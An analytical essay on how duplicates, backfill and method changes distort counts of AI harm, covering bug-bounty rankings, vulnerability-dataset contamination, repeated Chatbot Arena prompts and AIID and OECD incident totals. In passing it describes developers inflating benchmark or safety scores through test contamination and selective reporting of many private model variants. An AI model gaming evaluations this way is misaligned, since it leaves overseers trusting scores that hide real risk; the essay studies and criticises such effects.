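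HackerOne's scoring also gives contributors who want the top rank good reason to avoid duplicates, because reporting one flaw twice earns them almost nothing. If a customer accepts two reports from the same person and later finds that they have the same cause, HackerOne takes back the points for the second. It counts reports as duplicates if a single fix resolves them, much like the CVE rule on flaws that programmers can fix independently. XBOW used software to recognize cloned copies of the same website, apparently in response to these conditions, so that it wouldn't waste time finding one flaw repeatedly.

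Other scoring rules reward duplicates more. In September 2025, HackerOne introduced a separate system of points and prizes, described in its *Hacker Milestone Rewards Program*. The first five duplicates of a flaw earn 2 points each, while an original report earns 3 points for a minor flaw and 50 for a critical one. Six people who report the same minor flaw can collect 13 points among them, 10 of them for duplicates. HackenProof, a rival platform, gives 5 points for a duplicate and 10 for a minor flaw that gets fixed, according to its *Points Guide*. Intigriti, another platform, ranks people by reputation but also counts duplicates when it measures the most serious flaw each person has recently reported.

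These rewards are arguably fair, because someone who independently finds a flaw has done the same work as the person who found it a day earlier. HackerOne also says it wants to recognize more than the first finder. But the total number of points earned this way is a poor measure of how many flaws exist, and the rewards may add to the large number of repeat reports that software maintainers already receive.

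The main complaint about XBOW's ranking was that its reports had more volume than impact, rather than that they were duplicates. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* quotes Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, as saying that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in their impact on a business. XBOW's figures for its last 90 days show 296 of 885 rated reports classed as high or critical, which is a little better than Prins's comment suggests. HackerOne has since separated companies from individuals in its rankings. Companies evidently still value the top position, since Shinobi, which makes another AI tester, advertised its first place on the business list in August 2026.

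### Removing copies from training and test data

Contamination is a well-known problem in vulnerability detection. Researchers train a model on pieces of code labeled as safe or vulnerable and then test it on others. Programmers often copy code, so the same function can easily end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then label that function correctly because it appeared in training, without having learned to detect the vulnerability.

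*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset meant to ensure that no vulnerable function in the training data reappears in the test set. Its team merged four older collections, stripped out spaces and line breaks, and kept one copy of each function. A model with seven billion parameters had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68% on an older dataset called BigVul but 3% on PrimeVul.

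The drop can't be attributed entirely to removing duplicates. The team also corrected unreliable labels and tested models on newer code than they had trained on. Only about 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, which also makes a high F1 score hard to reach. If the test portion has the same mix, a program that called every function vulnerable would score about 6%. The old scores were a very poor guide to performance on PrimeVul, but this comparison can't show how much of the error came from duplicates. Measuring that would require removing the duplicates from BigVul, changing nothing else and retraining the model.

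PrimeVul also contains near-copies on purpose. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares newer detection systems on 5,480 PrimeVul pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The two may differ by a single line, and a model that can't tell them apart hasn't learned to recognize the flaw. Software that merged all similar functions would remove the hardest part of the test.

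As with the recount of the OECD's chatbot entries, the share of data that a clean-up removes isn't a duplication rate, and treating it as one can exaggerate duplication. A later paper, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), examined seven vulnerability datasets and cut their 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions by two-thirds, to 100,745. It describes all three rounds of this work as removing duplicates, but redundant pairs account for only 22,767 of the removals, or 7.5% of the original total. Most of the rest seem to have been faulty in other ways. In some, the "repaired" code was identical to the vulnerable code, and in others the same code appeared as vulnerable in one pair and repaired in another.

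The duplication rate also varied widely around the average. In CVEfixes, one of the seven datasets, 54% of the pairs were duplicates, so a model trained and tested on it could have an inflated score even if duplication was rare in most of the others.

### Repeated prompts in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena should be harder to contaminate than a fixed test. Visitors type any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. If the questions were always new, developers couldn't prepare for them.

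*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found many repeated prompts in 197,217 Chatbot Arena conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing exact and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%, and by 26.5% in the worst month. More importantly for contamination, 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. A developer with December's prompts would therefore have seen a small but useful part of January's test.

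To measure the benefit, the team then trained three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. Each copy answered 500 prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test set drawn from the site, and another language model judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the copies' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

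| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the general exam fell slightly, so Arena data made the model better at Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable. The model may have memorized some questions, or it may have learned what kind of answer Arena users like. The experiment measures the value of access to similar data, but Singh and colleagues didn't compare training data with and without copies of the test prompts, so repeated prompts could account for much of the gain or very little.

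LMArena disputes the result in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed list of 500 prompts and an automated judge, whereas people vote on new questions in the Arena. It concludes that the claimed gain of 112% doesn't apply to its ranking. LMArena is right about the size of the gain, but Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the Arena's rankings, so some advantage seems likely. LMArena's reply doesn't address the figures on repeated prompts.

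Most of the dispute concerned a different kind of repetition, in which one developer tests many similar models. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before it released Llama 4. If a developer publishes only the best result from many similar models, that result will be too high, because the top score is partly luck. LMArena answers that any developer may test several versions, and that the advantage is about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

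Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed LMArena was showing them too rarely. LMArena was defending its own ranking.

### Why a score is different from a total

Researchers have the complete list of prompts in a test set, so they can merge the copies, run the same model again and see what changes. Jin and colleagues came closest to a clean experiment because they kept the same answers and changed only the weights, so the effect they found was due to the copies alone. The events in an incident catalog can't be rerun. An editor who merges two entries about a lawsuit learns that the total was too high by one, but not how many similar cases no newspaper reported.

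These results don't carry over to catalogs of harm, because a test score is usually a proportion and a catalog's size is a sum. Entering every event in a catalog twice would double the total, but repeating every prompt in a test set would leave the share of successful attacks unchanged. Duplicates raise or lower a proportion only when the copied prompts get different results from the rest.

In safety tests, contamination usually makes AI look less dangerous. If a developer trains a model to refuse the requests in AdvBench, the model's rate of harmful answers on that set will fall, even if it still answers similar requests outside the set. The inflated safety score would then hide a risk without adding any entries to the AIID.

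## What the counts can say about whether AI harm is rising

People who argue that AI harm is rising often cite the AIID's annual totals of 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *Responsible AI* (2026) lists this increase among its main findings. It is a chapter of the latest AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 55% increase is too large for duplicates to explain, but wider news coverage and more intensive searching by editors could account for much of it.

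### One database behind many headlines

The same figures appear in many places. Our World in Data charts the AI Index's totals through 2024 in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and through 2025 in *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026). Booth's *TIME* article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) used the AIID directly and reported growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Its breakdown by type of harm came from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which sorts the AIID's entries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the 2026 *World Disasters Report* as another user of the tracker.

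Academic papers then cite the totals as established facts. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, October 2026) states that documented harm incidents "have more than doubled since 2023", based on the AI Index's figures of 149, 233 and 362. It also cites an 89% rise in attacks by hackers who use AI. That figure comes from a different source, the security company CrowdStrike, but it covers only one kind of attacker, so it can't confirm a trend across scams, car crashes and wrongful arrests.

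All these publications depend on one small group of editors. If the editors had searched twice as much in 2025 while the number of harmful events stayed the same, every publication would still have shown growth.

Stanford HAI also cites the OECD's monitor, where the number of incidents has risen sharply. But both catalogs rely on news, so more coverage of AI would raise both totals.

A survey in the same chapter comes closer to an independent check. The consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among the affected organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Incidents seem to have become more frequent in affected organizations, but the share of organizations affected does not seem to have grown. The apparent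 increase in frequency is based only on the 8% who reported incidents, and the survey excluded China. It also provides little information about harm to people outside these organizations, such as victims of deepfake scams.

### Past years keep growing

The AI Index's incident count for a given year depends on the edition. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, counted 123 incidents for 2023. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, reported 233 incidents for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023.

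| AI Index edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 93* | 123 | | |
| 2025 | | 149* | 233 | |
| 2026 | | | 233 | 362 |

*Calculated from the growth rate in that edition.

The total for 2023 thus grew by 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions. This backfill distorts growth rates because editors have had the least time to add late entries for the most recent year. The published increase of 56.4% compares a 2023 total that editors had been adding to for an extra year with the first published total for 2024. Comparing each year's first published figure is fairer and gives growth of 89% from 2023 to 2024 and 55% from 2024 to 2025. The headline figures suggest steady growth of about 55% a year, but the first published figures suggest that growth slowed. Even this comparison assumes that the AI Index took its data at about the same time each year and that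 editors added recent events equally quickly.

The 2026 edition of the AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024, the same figure as the previous year's edition. That figure is almost certainly out of date. Rao and colleagues counted 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025, and the highest incident number issued by the end of January 2026 was 1361, about 490 more. The AI Index counted only 362 incidents for 2025. Some of the remaining 130 or so will have happened in January 2026, but probably around 100 happened in 2024 or earlier and were added later.

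The figure for 2025 is out of date too. Atherton's list of new entries for May to July 2026 includes at least 37 about events from 2025 and at least four about events from 2024. The AI Index came out in April, before these entries were added, so the total for 2025 had probably reached at least 399 by the end of July. If the AI Index's figure for 2025 eventually grows by 21%, as the total for 2023 did, it will reach about 438. AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*, a guide to the site's tools, links to up-to-date charts of growth and of the delay between incidents and their first reports. It also includes a request that visitors not treat the database as "a static data product".

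Backfill makes comparisons over a decade especially weak. In the 2024 edition, Reuel noted that incidents had grown more than twentyfold since 2013. The count for 2023 was 123, so the count for 2013 was at most six. The AIID began as a spreadsheet in 2018, so somebody remembered or looked up those 2013 events at least five years later. Most failures from 2013 that drew little attention at the time are probably missing. The previous edition used a different catalog. The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023) reports that that edition took its figures from AIAAIC, which showed a 26-fold increase from 2012 to 2021.

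Reuel warned that better tracking might account for part of the rise, because earlier incidents may have gone unreported. The notes to Our World in Data's charts mention undercounting and revised totals but not this possibility. The true increase could be steeper or flatter than the charts show, but a reader of the notes could easily conclude that it must be steeper.

### Two versions of the OECD's series

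The OECD's monitor has a more serious break in its data. In November 2024, the OECD replaced the software it uses to decide what counts as an incident, and it has been reprocessing older entries since.

The old software searched each sentence for pairs of names, such as a company and its product, and judged whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. At the time, the OECD defined incidents broadly to include unexpected events that caused harm, might have caused harm or merely departed from a system's expected performance. Under the current rules, a potential harm is a hazard rather than an incident, and a harmless malfunction is neither unless it could plausibly have led to harm.

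The old software probably also let in many stories that didn't meet even the broad definition. The OECD tested it on 245 examples of incidents and 94 similar stories that didn't describe one. It found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the examples it labeled as incidents were correct. Those rates imply that it wrongly accepted about 27 of the 94 other stories, or 29%. Such stories may greatly outnumber incidents in real news. If there were ten for every incident, then at the same error rates only about a quarter of the stories the software accepted would describe incidents. The 94 stories were deliberately difficult, so it would have made fewer mistakes on ordinary AI news.

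This could explain why two accounts of the same monitor appear to contradict each other. Using data up to October 2024, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, found about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. Stanford HAI later charted 2020 to January 2026 and found a peak of 435, in the final month. The count for the month in early 2024 that once had 844 entries must therefore have fallen below 435.

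Part of the difference arises because Stanford HAI left out hazards. In spring 2026, hazards made up about 37% of the monitor's total. If the share was the same in early 2024, removing hazards would reduce the count from 844 to about 535, still well above 435. To explain the whole gap, hazards would have had to make up nearly half of the entries. The new method therefore probably also removed many entries, either by rejecting stories that the old software had accepted or by merging duplicates. The OECD could settle the question by publishing the counts for early 2024 under both methods.

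Cebrian and colleagues used the old series to forecast monthly incidents and hazards through 2030. Their method, exponential smoothing, extends a trend while giving more weight to recent months. They expected more than 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case, around 1,000 in the middle case and a decline in the best. In the autumn of 2026, the monitor was adding about 1,000 entries a month, including hazards. The forecast and the later count use different methods, and some of the new entries may describe older events, so the similar figures don't establish that the middle forecast came true four years early.

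*AI Incident Doubling Rate*, a short web note, gives a much larger growth figure for the OECD's monitor, a 21.8-fold increase from 2022 to 2024. The note also reports a doubling from 2023 to 2024, and together these figures imply almost elevenfold growth from 2022 to 2023. The origin of the 21.8 figure is unclear, but it fits the old series better than the new one. If 2024 had averaged as many as 844 entries a month, 2022 would have averaged about 39, which is plausible for a series that began at about 20 a month in 2018. The figure is not fit to cite without the two annual totals behind it, and even with them it would largely describe software that the OECD no longer uses.

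Figures from after the change are also hard to compare. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the monitor's average at about 330 a month in 2025. Stanford HAI's average for the six months to January 2026 was 326, excluding hazards. The number of incidents had barely changed if the earlier figure also excluded hazards, but had risen considerably if it included them.

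### When all AI news grows

A rising number of incidents may simply reflect more news coverage of AI. In the OECD's monitor, the number of incidents has increased, but their share of all AI-related news events has remained stable. If newspapers publish 1,000 AI stories in one month and 3,000 in the same month two years later, and 3% describe harm each time, the number of incidents rises from 30 to 90.

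A stable share of harm stories is evidence against the idea that AI news has become much more dominated by harm, but it doesn't prove that actual harm stayed the same. Newspapers write more about AI partly because more people use it, and more use creates more opportunities for harm. Harm and use could therefore have grown together, or journalists could have become more interested in AI as a whole while harm hardly changed. The share is less sensitive than the total to some kinds of duplication. If the software splits harmful and harmless stories equally often, both counts grow and the share stays the same.

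Shares can also mislead in other ways. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's coverage into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares grow, some shrink, and some rise and fall. A theme's share can shrink while its count grows. If stories about privacy fell from 20% of 100 entries to 10% of 300, their number would rise from 20 to 30. Themes with long court cases may also gain share because the monitor enters the same case again after its four-day window closes.

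### How much duplication would have to change

Duplication affects a trend only if the number of entries per event changes. Duplication alone could explain the AIID's increase from 233 to 362 entries only if entries per event had risen from 1.0 to 1.55, which would make more than a third of the 2025 entries duplicates. No evidence suggests that the AIID has anywhere near that many. Even a rise from 1.0 to 1.1, which would be a serious lapse in editing, would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

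Duplication can matter much more for a narrow subject in the OECD's monitor. Its entries on chatbots and self-harm grew 9.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the number of individual cases only tripled. Researchers studying such a subject should check each entry before calculating a trend.

A change in the share of events recorded is a much more plausible explanation for the rise in the AIID's total. If editors recorded 5% of harmful events in 2024 and 7.8% in 2025, the total would have grown by about 55% even if the number of harmful events stayed the same. Nobody knows the true share, but it could easily shift by that much. In Booth's article, Atherton said that growing media scrutiny of AI accounts for part of the rise.

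How quickly the AIID issues new incident numbers also varies with the editors' work, as the Kosovo search showed. Atherton (2025) listed 101 new numbers for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month, down from roughly 40 a month earlier that year, though AI is unlikely to have become less harmful in those months.

### Harm per conversation

The number of harmful events can also rise while a system becomes safer. If three times as many people use a chatbot and the share of their conversations that go wrong halves, total harm increases by 50%. To separate growth in use from changes in safety, an analyst needs an estimate of exposure.

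Mengesha and colleagues made one for the self-harm question that they had also put to the AIID and the OECD's monitor. No public source gives the number of US conversations in which users sought such support, or how many got a harmful reply, so they built the estimate in four steps:

1. They started with the number of people who used ChatGPT each week, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
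2. They scaled this up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. That gave about 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. They applied a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate how often ChatGPT replied badly. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, when OpenAI had introduced GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

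The estimated number of at-risk conversations grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful reply rose by about two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of at-risk conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

By the paper's figures, harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure grew by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.57 of its earlier level (1.7 / 3). The paper swaps the numerator and denominator, printing 3 / 1.7 = 0.55, but it correctly concludes that the rate fell.

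To allow for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly drew the four annual estimates at random from plausible ranges. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Exposure rose while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the results, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% could not be classified. Harm per conversation therefore fell in about 86% of the results that could be classified. These percentages reflect the team's judgment rather than a measured probability, because they depend on error ranges that the team estimated only roughly.

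The choice of whole years also hides a sharp turn. The same inputs give a very different picture week by week. (The July figures are approximate because the team had to estimate user numbers between the published ones.)

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US chatbot users per week | 34 million | about 170 million | 243 million |
| At-risk conversations per week | 51,000 | about 255,000 | 365,000 |
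| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations per week | 31,000 | about 150,000 | 29,000 |

By this estimate, harmful conversations rose almost fivefold until July 2025 and then fell by about four-fifths, back to roughly where they started. The annual totals show an increase because there were so many harmful conversations in the first seven months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period.

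The sudden improvement in the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. By late 2025, other companies' products had about 40% of the traffic. If none of them had improved, the total for 2025 would be about 5.3 million harmful conversations, or 44% of those at risk. That is still lower than 60%, so the conclusion about harm per conversation holds. But there would have been about 105,000 harmful conversations a week in December, more than three times as many as in January 2024. The estimate has no direct data on these other chatbots, so it cannot show whether total harm was still elevated at the end of 2025.

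Other assumptions are open to question. The 0.15% figure comes from October 2025, but the estimate uses it for both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over that time, exposure grew even faster than estimated. OpenAI graded its own models and tested them on especially challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for typical ones. Some users may also have chosen older models. Companion apps such as Character.AI are much smaller than ChatGPT but popular with teenagers, who figure in many of the best-known deaths. An average over all users could hide a worsening problem on those apps.

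The number of users has little effect on the estimate of harm per conversation, because the same user figures determine both exposure and harm, but it does affect the estimate of total harm. When the harmful-reply rate falls from 60% one year to 33% the next, total harm rises only if exposure grows more than 1.8-fold. Mengesha and colleagues also cite a survey in which the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled from 2024 to 2025. If at-risk conversations had doubled instead of tripling, total harm would have risen by only about 11%.

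The catalogs gave a poor picture of this trend. The AIID's matching entries rose sixfold, from two to twelve, while the estimated number of harmful conversations less than doubled. The catalog therefore exaggerated the growth, and it also missed almost all of the events, with twelve entries against an estimated 4 million harmful conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of these conversations probably didn't lead to an injury or death that a newspaper would report. But a catalog of newsworthy tragedies can't show how often chatbots give dangerous replies.

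### Harms that never reach a catalog

Williams and Scurrell call the AI Index's figures "severe underestimates", and they are very probably right about the level. At the McKinsey survey's rate of 8%, 400 organizations in a group of just 5,000 would have had incidents, and most of those would have had more than one. The AIID has only 362 incidents for the whole world in 2025.

Many failures go unnoticed even inside the company responsible. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In medicine, Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about the failures they do find.

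The law requires AI companies to disclose very little. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, such as a death, grave damage to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It applies to high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 applies only to a few leading developers. Under that law, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. A deepfake scam that took a retiree's savings would probably not have to be reported under any of these laws.

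Even the incidents that companies must report may never reach a public catalog. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU law go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them, and that the two state laws don't require public disclosure either. The legal thresholds therefore have little direct effect on the AIID's current total, which comes mostly from news, but they matter because the laws could have filled gaps in news coverage and probably won't.

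Catalogs that recorded 1% of events every year would miss almost all of them but still show the correct growth rate. Undercounting makes growth look too slow only if the recorded share falls over time, and too fast only if it rises.

For some harms, the share of incidents that catalogs record may well be falling. A newspaper might report the first voice-cloning scam in a town but not the fiftieth. The AIID's editors also have limited time, so they couldn't process five times as many cases if harm grew fivefold. Automated systems can cause harm far faster than any catalog can record it. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour around the start of 2026. Mengesha and colleagues argue that catalogs are the wrong tool for harms this common, which should be measured with population surveys and data from the companies.

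Greater media interest, more local searching and new contributors push the recorded share in the other direction. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Conclusions that survive both errors

For most kinds of harm, a catalog's total is a reasonable lower bound on the number of events, despite some duplicates. Reported incidents have also increased. The first published totals rose from 123 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and no plausible amount of duplication would reverse that trend. But these figures alone are not enough to establish that the number of actual events rose. That number could have stayed flat if the share recorded nearly tripled. That would be a large change, but it is possible because journalists' interest in AI was growing so quickly and the share was probably small to begin with.

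The growth in use makes a rise in total harm more likely. The estimate for US chatbots is that weekly users grew about sevenfold in two years, so harm per user would have had to fall by about 86% to keep the total flat. OpenAI's tests suggest that harm from ChatGPT's replies about suicide fell by roughly that much, after an effort to fix a problem that had brought lawsuits and bad publicity. It would be surprising if every other kind of chatbot harm had fallen as far. This argument relies on the growth in use and hardly at all on the catalogs' totals.

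The claim that AI is becoming more dangerous per use has much weaker support. The self-harm estimate suggests the opposite, and the stable share of AI news stories that are about harm doesn't support the claim either. Testing it requires a measure of use. For automated cars, analysts can compare crash reports with distance traveled, as long as they count a crash reported by two companies only once. Most AI products have no comparable public data.

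The lack of data is worst for deliberate misuse. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors grew the most of any group, about eightfold since 2022. Criminals don't publish how many scams they attempt, and most failed attempts leave no record. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks, they couldn't classify the trend for either. They could classify the trend for voice-cloning fraud only by using a rough figure for how many people might be exposed, rather than the number scammers had targeted. An eightfold rise could mean that there are more attackers, each attacker makes more attempts, more attempts succeed, or more victims recognize a fake. Readers can't tell from the catalogs which of these explains the rise.
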